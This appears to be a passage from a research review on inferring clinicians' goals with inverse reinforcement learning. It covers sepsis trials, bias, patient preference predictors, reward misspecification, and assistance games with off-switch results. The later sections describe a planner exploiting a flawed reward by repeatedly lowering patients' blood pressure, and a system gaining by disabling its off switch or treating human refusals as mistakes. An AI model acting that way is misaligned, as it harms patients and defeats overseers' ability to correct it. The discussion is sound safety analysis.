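A randomized trial has since tested starting vasopressin earlier. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched between two strategies, which recommended vasopressin once other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Clinicians could depart from either strategy. *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (Quotidiano Sanità, 2026) reports that a study of 3,959 patients in 13 American hospitals found no benefit from starting earlier. This is almost certainly the same trial, because *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (Europa Press, 2026) attributes the finding to Intermountain Health in Salt Lake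 City.

The trial compared fixed thresholds, so the learned rule might still help by picking the right patients. But the rule's main recommendation was to start earlier in most patients, and the two thresholds lie on either side of the doses at which the rule and the clinicians typically started. If 40% of patients normally die, an odds ratio of 0.81 would reduce that to about 35%, and a trial of this size would probably have detected the difference. Confounding now looks like the most likely explanation for much of the 2025 result.

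### The evidence ladder

*The Evidence Ladder* (Yunfan Zhao, September 2026) arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy in six rungs. Higher rungs depend on lower ones but don't replace them. The last column of the table applies the rungs to the vasopressin rule.

| Rung | Question | Typical evidence | The vasopressin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem reflect clinical reality? | Review by those affected, and reasons for the states, actions and reward | Critics dispute the reward and the state |
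| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? | Checks of overlap, confounding, missing data and timing | A modest unrecorded factor could explain the result |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Several estimators, uncertainty and simple baselines | Favourable, but against weak baselines |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, altered assumptions and worst cases | Not with two-hour steps or equal reward weights |
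| Prospective study | Does it help in real use? | Silent trials, randomization or controlled introduction | Not tested in the 2025 study |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring, response to change and repeat audits | Not reached |

In a silent trial, the system makes recommendations for live patients, but staff don't see them. This can reveal missing data and absurd advice without putting patients at risk, but not how staff would react. Once staff see the advice, they may accept, delay or ignore it, so the study is then testing the clinician and model together. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* therefore asks researchers to specify when clinicians can override a policy and how they will analyze overrides.

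It also recommends that researchers test, as a primary analysis, how sensitive the policy is to the reward. If small changes in the reward's weights lead to very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with their specification and can't claim to have found the best policy. Absolute prohibitions should be built in as rules, because a policy that incurs even a large penalty can still score best if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

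The ladder tests whether a policy helps. A policy could reach the top even if its reward doesn't match any clinician's goals, so anyone who claims to have inferred clinicians' goals still needs the earlier tests of the reward.

### A trial in a classroom

Islam tested a policy learned from demonstrations on live users, though they were students and not patients. The trial used the same probability tutoring program as the earlier experiments, with 104 undergraduates and three ways to tackle a problem: solve it alone, study a worked example, or solve it together with the program. Islam randomly assigned them to three groups:

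- **Imitation.** Students chose, and the program stepped in only when its policy disagreed. The policy came from the choices of 244 earlier students, weighted by learning as in HALIDE.
- **Reinforcement learning.** This worked the same way, but the policy maximized learning gains in data from 2,716 earlier students.
- **Random.** The program picked at random and students had no say. Islam calls this group "Expert" because experts had designed all three options.

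The learning gain is the improvement in test score divided by the largest improvement possible.

| | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 26 | 27 | 27 |
| Final test score | 0.908 | 0.842 | 0.846 |
| Average learning gain | 0.685 | 0.485 | 0.331 |
| Hours with the program | 1.52 | 1.11 | 1.44 |
| Choices overridden | 28.2% | 66.7% | No choice |

The imitation group did best, but the evidence is weak. Tests across all three groups found no significant difference in any learning measure. In one-sided comparisons, imitation beat the random group on four of five measures but beat reinforcement learning on only one, with p = 0.048, which would be about 0.10 in a two-sided test. Islam excluded students with perfect scores on the first test, which left 16 in the random group, and then added 11 from the previous semester, so the comparison with the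 random group isn't fully randomized. One student in that group had a learning gain of −3.00, which lowered the group's average by 0.13. The imitation group also spent 25 minutes longer with the program than the reinforcement learning group. Islam counts this as engagement, but the extra practice may explain some of the difference in scores.

The policies differed much more clearly in how often they overrode students. The reinforcement learning policy overrode 12 of its 39 students on all ten of their choices, and it never assigned joint problem-solving. The imitation policy never overrode 13 of its 39 students. Both groups made similar choices at first but diverged later, which suggests that being overruled changed students' choices. Records from before a system is introduced can't be used to detect this kind of effect.

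Still, a policy can have a low override rate without adapting to individual students. Under the imitation policy, students solved 82% of the problems alone. They had chosen to do so 62% of the time, so a fixed rule of always solving alone would have overridden only 38% of their choices. No group in the trial followed that rule, so the trial can't show whether the learned policy was better than giving everyone more practice.

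## Whose wishes the model captures

A reward can pass every test in the last section and still reflect the hospital's interests as well as the patient's. Clinicians try to help the patient in front of them, but they also have other patients waiting, protocols to follow and a limited number of beds. Payment and the fear of a lawsuit may also make some treatments more attractive than others. All of these can affect a decision, but the record doesn't show which of them did.

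In *Resuscitation discussion practices*, a survey of European geriatricians, half of the respondents named lack of time as a barrier to discussing resuscitation orders. When the medical team considered resuscitation futile, 38% said that staff would still attempt it if the patient or next of kin asked. A patient may therefore have no order against resuscitation because nobody had time to discuss one, and staff may attempt resuscitation because the family wants it. A researcher who assumed that every choice was for the patient's medical benefit would misread both cases.

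In the two-state example, clinicians act as if treating a patient with normal pressure carries a penalty of 2.2, in units of the noise scale. They may put the harm to the patient at 1.5 and the extra work of setting up an infusion at 0.7. Or they may put the harm at 3.0 but subtract 0.8 because they feel that treating protects them from blame if the patient gets worse. A system meant to serve patients should use 1.5 in the first case and 3.0 in the second, but inverse reinforcement learning gives 2.2 in both.

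A change that affects only one of these interests could distinguish the two cases. If extra staff took over setting up infusions, clinicians would treat normal pressure 18% of the time in the first case and still 10% in the second. If a new law removed the threat of blame, the rate would stay at 10% in the first case and fall to 5% in the second. Real changes rarely happen in isolation. For example, a hospital that hires more nurses may also start admitting sicker patients.

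### When treatment differs between groups

An inferred reward can also give different weight to different groups of patients. The Boston study raises this concern because Black patients' treatment for low blood pressure departed further from the consensus. Suppose clinicians treat low pressure 80% of the time in one group and 60% of the time in another group with the same recorded measurements. Under the softmax choice rule, the inferred value of treating exceeds that of waiting by 1.39σ in the first group but only 0.41σ in the second, so clinicians seem to care less about the second group's recovery.

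That may be true, and the cause may be prejudice. But the rate would also be 60% if a quarter of the second group were in hospitals with no available infusion pumps and clinicians treated the rest 80% of the time. It would be the same if that quarter instead had an unrecorded heart condition that made the drug dangerous. If the cause is prejudice, clinicians should treat the second group like the first. If it is a shortage of pumps, the hospitals need more pumps. If it is the heart condition, giving the drug to more of these patients would harm them.

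In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus recommend using experiments and expert knowledge to tell such causes apart. They suggest, for example, showing clinicians two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. Invented patients have no hidden illnesses and equal access to care, so a difference in the recommended treatment would be good evidence of bias. Finding no difference would rule out the name as a source of bias, but little else.

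Deleting the patient's group from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other variables, such as insurance or address, can contain much of the same information.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this kind of problem in an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. The algorithm scored patients by their predicted health-care costs. The researchers compared these scores with signs of illness in patients' records. Their data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Among patients the algorithm rated as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

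The algorithm predicted costs fairly well, but its predictions understated Black patients' needs. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. A larger share of the spending on Black patients also went to emergencies, such as complications of diabetes.

To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off for extra help. NIHCM's *Research Insights* explains that they replaced patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. In the simulation, the Black share of patients getting extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also tested alternative algorithms, judging each by how much it reduced the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients with the same score.

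Spending, like a treatment log, records what the health system did. If some patients get less treatment because it is harder for them to obtain, a reward inferred from the log will make their recovery look less important or their treatment less useful. Testing on held-out data won't reveal this, because the held-out patients had the same unequal access. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem because the records also contained measures of health that didn't depend on cost. Anyone who infers goals from treatment needs a similar check, such as patients' outcomes or patients' statements about what they want.

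### What patients want and what relatives think they want

Patients' medical records often don't match their stated wishes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which orders in the medical record matched patients' stated wishes for end-of-life care only 30.2% of the time.

An order can also mean different things in different groups. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this both to historical mistrust and to cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on these orders could mistake distrust of doctors for a wish to be resuscitated.

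When a patient can't speak for themselves, a relative or someone else the patient has chosen usually decides for them. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, this surrogate should make the choice the patient would have made. If the patient's wishes are unknown, the usual standard is the patient's *best interests*.

Researchers test surrogates by asking patients what they would want in imagined situations and asking surrogates to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, and found that surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. Some individual studies are more encouraging. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context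 of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% and included one study in which surrogates did better after hearing patients talk about their values.

Even these figures can make surrogates look better informed than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether patients would accept a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted it, so a stranger who always said yes would have done better. A statistic called kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

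κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Since 97.5% of the surrogates also said yes, chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is only 0.18. This was the highest kappa in any of the study's four scenarios.

Couples also overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared the answers of 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland with those of their partners. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Yet 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), not counting those who said they had no idea. People who felt more confident were more accurate on average but still made many mistakes.

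### Predicting wishes from other people's answers

If strangers can do as well as relatives by guessing the usual answer, a statistical model might do better than both. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple version in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Their rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. It was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates in the same scenarios. Both figures are above 68%, probably because the chosen scenarios were easier than the rest.

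Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this into a formal proposal for a *patient preference predictor* in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, their values and the treatments they would want in various situations. A model would then compare an incapacitated patient with similar people in the survey and estimate the probability that the patient would want a given treatment.

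*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) describes a working version. Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether someone would want CPR. One used demographic data, another used data likely to be in health records, and the third added more information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

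The best model may be only about five percentage points more accurate than always predicting that a person wants CPR. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a study of 1,469 older adults from the same Swiss survey programme, 65.2% wanted CPR. If the share was similar among Starke and colleagues' participants, always predicting "yes" would be right about 65% of the time.

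The same study found that only 9.3% of people knew how unlikely a 70-year-old is to survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital with CPR. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely not to want CPR. A model that predicted people's answers perfectly could therefore still reproduce answers based on a false belief, much as a reward inferred from a clinician's decisions can include their mistakes as preferences.

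### Predicting wishes from a person's own words

Some critics object to basing the decision on what similar people want. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a *personalised* patient preference predictor, or P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. The P4 would be a language model further trained on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records, questionnaires and interviews.

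Several groups have tested how well language models learn a person's preferences from examples. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*) used 50 synthetic patients based on the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each chose between pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

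GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models may do better. But *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026) points out that accuracy of about 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences. Accuracy on such data doesn't show that a model can tell one patient's priorities from another's, which is the purpose of a personalised predictor.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested this more directly, though the choices were about which patient should get a kidney, not about people's own care. Giving language models 20 of a person's choices hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices reached 82.4% accuracy, so the examples contained enough information about the individual, but the language models failed to use it.

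The P4 itself is at an early stage. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page from the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. It gives no sample size and no comparison with relatives or a simple rule, so the figure is hard to interpret.

### Whether a correct prediction is enough

Part of the case for predictors is that the present system is hard on families. David Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates, and HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden* reports that distress often lasted months and sometimes years. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues add that some patients have nobody to decide for them. A predictor no better than the average relative could still be an improvement for these patients.

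Some critics think accuracy is the wrong standard. Suppose a model correctly predicts that an elderly widower would refuse a ventilator, on the basis that most men like him do. His own reason is that he watched his brother die on one, which played no part in the prediction. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, ethicists who later helped build the Swiss predictor, argued that respecting patients' autonomy requires understanding the reasoning behind their preferences, and that a P4 can't do this.

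Earp and colleagues reply that it is useful to know whether someone wants a treatment even if nobody knows why, and that relatives often don't know the reason either. This is a good reply when a prediction is one piece of evidence among several, but knowing the reasons also helps show when a prediction should change. If the widower feared months on a ventilator, he might still accept one for two days after an operation, and a model given only his age and sex could not account for that difference.

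A P4 might find such reasons. Earp and colleagues imagine one that cites an old email in which a patient said he would never want to be kept alive in the condition of a friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. However, *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if the patient's data contain relevant evidence like this email, the family can read it themselves, so the prediction is unnecessary. If the data contain no such evidence, the model has little to base a personal prediction on. The argument seems strongest when there is one clear statement, and weaker when the evidence is many small hints that no relative would have time to put together.

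In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported predictors. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

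Past choices may also be a poor guide to present wishes. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025), 15 people trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them over five rounds of scenarios, and nine revised at least one stated preference along the way. Their lifestyle preferences stayed fairly stable, while their goals for care and their views on pain and cost varied more. Some of them may not have had a settled view before someone asked, in which case a model could not have inferred one from their old emails.

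Earp and colleagues discuss having a P4 draft an advance directive, which the person then corrects while still able to. This would largely answer the objection about reasons, because the person would have approved the result. The directive can't reflect a change of mind after the person loses capacity, so staff would still need to ask how the patient feels now, as far as the patient can express it.

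## What happens when a system acts on the inferred goals

Two inferred rewards can fit past decisions equally well. Choosing the wrong one may do little harm if people use it only to study those decisions. The choice matters much more once a system picks treatments by maximizing that reward, especially if the system can take actions that clinicians never took.

Rewards A and B both fit the two-state record perfectly. Low pressure is better than normal pressure under reward A and worse under reward B. If only the recorded actions are available, the best policy under either reward is to treat low pressure and leave normal pressure alone. Suppose the system also controls a sedative that can take a patient from normal to low pressure in one step. No clinician in the record used it this way, so there is no evidence about the reward for doing so. The designers set that reward to 0, the same as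 for waiting at normal pressure.

This table gives the value of starting at normal pressure, if the system always treats low pressure:

| What the system does at normal pressure | Value under reward A | Value under reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits | 2.3 | −5.8 |
| Lowers the pressure once, then always waits | 4.5 | −11.1 |
| Lowers the pressure every time | 12.4 | −30.9 |

A planner that maximizes reward A lowers the patient's pressure, treats the patient, and lowers the pressure again after recovery, because A gives 2.37 for each treatment at low pressure. Patients then have low pressure in 56% of steps instead of 11%. A planner that maximizes reward B never lowers the pressure. If B is the clinicians' true reward, planning with A results in a regret of about 25.

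Tests on the recorded decisions can't catch this error, because rewards A and B lead to the same choice in all of them. The error comes from A's reward of 0 for lowering the pressure. That reward would have to be −7.4 for A to lead to the same choices as B outside the recorded decisions too, and nobody could work out that number without knowing that B was right. The designers could forbid this use of the sedative, but in a model with hundreds of states and dozens of actions, they may not think of every harmful loop.

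### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose instead that clinicians lowered normal pressure in one decision out of 1,000, perhaps for a procedure. A researcher learns a reward that is correct except that it is 7.4 too high for this action. Averaged over the clinicians' decisions, the error is less than 0.01. Yet a planner that maximizes the learned reward lowers the pressure in 44% of steps, and its regret is still about 25.

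The average error weights each decision by how often clinicians made it, while regret depends on which actions the new policy takes. A planner tends to choose actions with high learned rewards, and some of those rewards are high only because of estimation error. Large errors are most likely for actions that clinicians rarely took.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a limit on the damage. Their theorem covers any reward that correlates with the true one across the decisions of an existing policy, here the clinicians'. Let ρ be that correlation, and measure each gain as the new policy's average reward per step minus the clinicians', in standard deviations of that reward. Then

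true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

The χ² term measures how far the new policy departs from the clinicians' policy in the states it reaches and the actions it takes. It is the sum of (new frequency)²/(old frequency) over all states and actions, minus 1. The theorem requires that the correlation be positive and that the new policy never take an action in a state where clinicians never took it.

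The original sedative example fails the second condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any real improvement. If clinicians lower the pressure once in 1,000 decisions, χ² is about 200. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the theorem would then guarantee a real improvement only if the gain in learned reward exceeded two standard deviations per step. Researchers can't calculate the correlation without knowing the true reward, so they have to guess how far to let the system depart from what clinicians do.

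Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea on simulated diabetes patients. The true reward measured health, while the reward used in training put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The starting policy dosed insulin reasonably.

| Training method | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | −72.6 |
| Maximize the flawed reward | −599.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for choosing different actions | −74.8 |
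| The same, with a penalty for reaching different states and taking different actions there | −47.6 |
| Maximize the true reward | −43.4 |

Penalizing different actions didn't help much, because a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time can look similar at every decision and still push glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual states prevents this drift. But the table shows results for each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers picked using the true reward. A hospital couldn't pick the strength that way, although the state-based penalty also worked well over a wider range of strengths.

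### Treating the reward as evidence

Another approach is to keep several possible goals in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the key assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good results, by their true standard, in the environment they had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

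P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × P(written reward | true reward)

The same reasoning applies to an inferred reward. Among the recorded actions, the policy that is best under reward A is also best under reward B, so a designer who specifies A might really want B. The designer wasn't thinking about the sedative, so choosing A is no evidence that lowering pressure is acceptable.

The system then plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this, such as maximizing the worst case over a sample of possible rewards, or comparing each state with a familiar baseline. Compared with leaving normal pressure alone, repeatedly lowering it gains about 10 under reward A and loses about 25 under reward B. A worst-case planner won't lower it as long as B is one of the possible rewards. A planner that averages over the two rewards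 will lower it if it assigns A a probability above 71%.

The worst-case rule would also reject a useful new drug if the drug looked harmful under any reward on the list.

### Assistance games and the off switch

In an assistance game, the system can also learn about the goal while it works. A person and the system act in the same environment and share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on both their actions. Only the person knows the goal θ at the start, so the system gives each possible goal a probability and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a version of this game in 2016, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Unlike the clinicians in old records, the person can choose actions to show the system what they want, and the system can check with them before doing something irreversible.

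Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when such a system gains by letting a person stop it. The system has a plan that is worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person approves with probability π(U). The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

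Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

If the person approves good plans and stops bad ones every time, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the system thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

For example, suppose a system assigns an 80% probability to reward A and 20% to reward B, and plans to keep lowering pressure that is already normal. Carrying out the plan has an expected gain of about 3. First asking a clinician who knows the true reward raises the expected gain to about 8, because the system then carries out the plan only if A is right.

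Real people make mistakes. If the clinician gives the wrong answer at random with some fixed probability, asking is still better as long as that probability is below 38%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general condition for a system whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v. Waiting is better than the alternatives when

|μ| × P(correction) < v × E[π′(U)]

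In a correction, the person overrides the system's best guess, and π′(U) is how fast the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better. The left side is the expected loss if corrections came at random, like power cuts. The right side is larger when the system is less certain and the person's answer depends more on whether the plan is good. Deferring can be a mistake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

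Making a system more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. The model also assumes that the person's answer is the system's only source of information about U. A system with other sources might do better by disabling its off switch, learning more, and then deciding for itself.

### When deference fails

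If the system's probability for reward A rises from 80% to 99%, asking the clinician is worthwhile only when the clinician is wrong less than about 2.5% of the time. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the general objection that once a system has learned all it can about its goal by observing people, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let them overrule it.

Some defenders of the approach reply that a system which has correctly learned what people want doesn't need correcting. That is fair if learning leads to the right answer, but the two-state record can't show whether reward A or reward B is right, because both predict the same behaviour. A system that starts out assigning 99% probability to A will still assign it 99% after any number of recorded decisions. The clinician's answers could change that probability, but only if the system asks for them.

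The problem is worse if the designers left reward B off the list. The system then assigns A a probability of 1 and would treat every refusal to lower a patient's pressure as a mistake. Ryan Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that an off switch shouldn't depend on designers getting the list of possible goals exactly right. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that can override the rest of the system even when its reward or starting beliefs are wrong. The system must also have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks such a system could still fit within the assistance-game framework.

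*Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game system will shut down when it should under four conditions. One is that the system knows everything the person has observed. Clinicians often notice signs that no sensor records, so a hospital system would probably fail this condition. Failing it removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that the system would resist shutdown, because the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

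*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes a system that already tries to serve a person's interests, and that building one is an unsolved problem. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts shutdown. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether people have a single utility function for a system to be uncertain about. If a family can't say how much suffering another month of life is worth, the right trade-off may not exist, in which case no list of possible rewards would contain it.

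### Recent tests of assistance games

Until recently, most assistance games had only about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. The assistant's neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

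The assistant cut a simulated builder's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house itself. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert's help built only 3%. Real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. The first assistant also learned from corrections, so when a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

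This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a larger scale, but the task was forgiving. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so it had learned from very similar goals. Players could also remove a wrong block, while a wrong drug dose may do lasting harm.

The assistant also depended on a good model of the builder. Models that maximized the reward built much faster than people, and models trained to imitate people built too slowly. The researchers got the best results by combining planning with an imitation model trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people.

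Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can be impossible to correct in the short term. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two shapes. If the person wants the first shape, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. If they want the second, the side and the top are equally good. Suppose the robot starts with probability b on the first shape and assumes that the person always makes a good move, choosing at random if there are two. After the person puts a block at the side, the probability becomes

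2b/(1 + b)

If b is below one third, the result is below one half, so the robot still builds the second shape. If the person puts the block on top, the robot also builds the second shape. A person who wants the first shape therefore can't get it.

The proposed solution is for the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would then put the block on top, so a block at the side indicates the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, for a certain class of games, this assumption lets the robot identify the goal in a single step. The method suits live use better than old records, because past clinicians weren't choosing treatments to teach a future system.

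*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for assistance games that repeat many times. In the long run, the person and the assistant together earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely doubted conjecture in complexity theory is true. The person must also follow an algorithm, which would be demanding for clinicians. The person's goal may change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does.

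### Staying close to what clinicians do

Limiting a system to familiar behaviour is a simpler safeguard than keeping a list of possible goals. It would prevent the loop with the sedative even if the designers had never thought of reward B. But, like behaviour cloning, it preserves the clinicians' mistakes. A strict limit would also keep the system from using a better new drug until clinicians had used it.

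Uncertainty about the goal allows more improvement, but only if the true goal is among the possibilities and someone gives the system reliable answers. In hospitals, the two approaches seem to work best together. The system could choose among treatments clinicians already use in similar patients, and ask before trying anything else. It should also ask when a series of ordinary choices is taking a patient into an unusual state, because the insulin example shows that checking each dose separately isn't enough.

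### When the model changes the records

Once clinicians follow a system's advice, new records partly reflect that advice. Suppose clinicians treat a certain kind of borderline patient 60% of the time, and the system recommends the most common action, which is to treat. If clinicians accept this advice in half of cases and use their own judgement in the rest, the treatment rate rises to 80%.

A researcher who fits the softmax choice rule to the new records would conclude that clinicians now value treating 1.39σ more than waiting, up from 0.41σ, although nobody's opinion has changed. The advice would match 80% of decisions instead of 60%, so the system would seem more accurate. The share of untreated patients would fall from 40% to 20%, leaving less evidence about whether waiting works just as well.

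To track what clinicians think, a hospital can ask them to enter their choice before they see the advice. It should also record what the system recommended and whether they changed their minds. Another option is to withhold the advice in a random sample of cases and refit the model only to those. The sample has to be random because clinicians who ignore advice probably do so for unusual patients. Even in those cases, clinicians who have used the system for a year may choose differently than they did before they used it. In Islam's classroom trial, being overruled seemed to change what students chose later.

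### How much authority to give the system

The evidence a system needs depends on what it does with its model.

| Authority | What the system does | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | Reports how clinicians treat similar patients | Accurate, calibrated predictions for new patients, including in important subgroups |
| Flag | Points out unusual decisions for someone to review | Blind review showing how many flagged and unflagged decisions were mistakes |
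| Recommend | Suggests a treatment before the clinician decides | Tests of the reward and of missing information, a silent trial, and then a trial in which staff see the advice |
| Act | Treats patients without prior approval | A trial of the system acting alone, fixed limits on its actions, a tested override, and continuing checks |

Neither describing nor flagging requires an inferred reward. A system that flagged every departure from the most common action in the two-state example would flag 11% of decisions, and reviewers would have to sort the slips from the good decisions.

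A wrongly inferred reward does harm when a system uses it to recommend or carry out treatment. A clinician might reject advice to lower a healthy patient's blood pressure, but a system acting alone would lower it. Evidence that a system's advice helps clinicians doesn't show that the system is safe without them, because they may have been catching its errors.

### A staged pilot in Utah

In October 2026, a pilot began in Utah that moves an AI from recommending to acting in stages. The company Nolla Health can use its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. The AI may not use inverse reinforcement learning at all, but the oversight would suit a system that does. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

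| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not given |

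The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state before moving to the next stage. The agreement lasts 12 months, doesn't endorse the technology, and bars the company from using its terms of service to avoid liability for harm.

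The agreement target is a fairly strict test of whether the AI prescribes as physicians would. If physicians agreed with only 90% of its prescriptions on average, the AI would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases. But physicians who see the AI's prescription first may approve something they wouldn't have chosen, so it would be better to have them write their own before seeing it. Agreement also doesn't show that patients get better. Even if none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could be as high as 3%.

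Utah's other pilots cover only renewals of existing prescriptions. For psychiatric drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the company Legion to reach more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which a physician reviews in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The company Doctronic started a broader renewal pilot earlier. About three months in, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefit yet. Clinicians still had to authorize every request at that point. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI generally agreed with physicians over the first five months, though the sample was small and the data came from the company's own physicians.

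The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The board complained that the state hadn't consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. An AI could agree with physicians on every renewal request and still cause this harm if nobody examines the patient.

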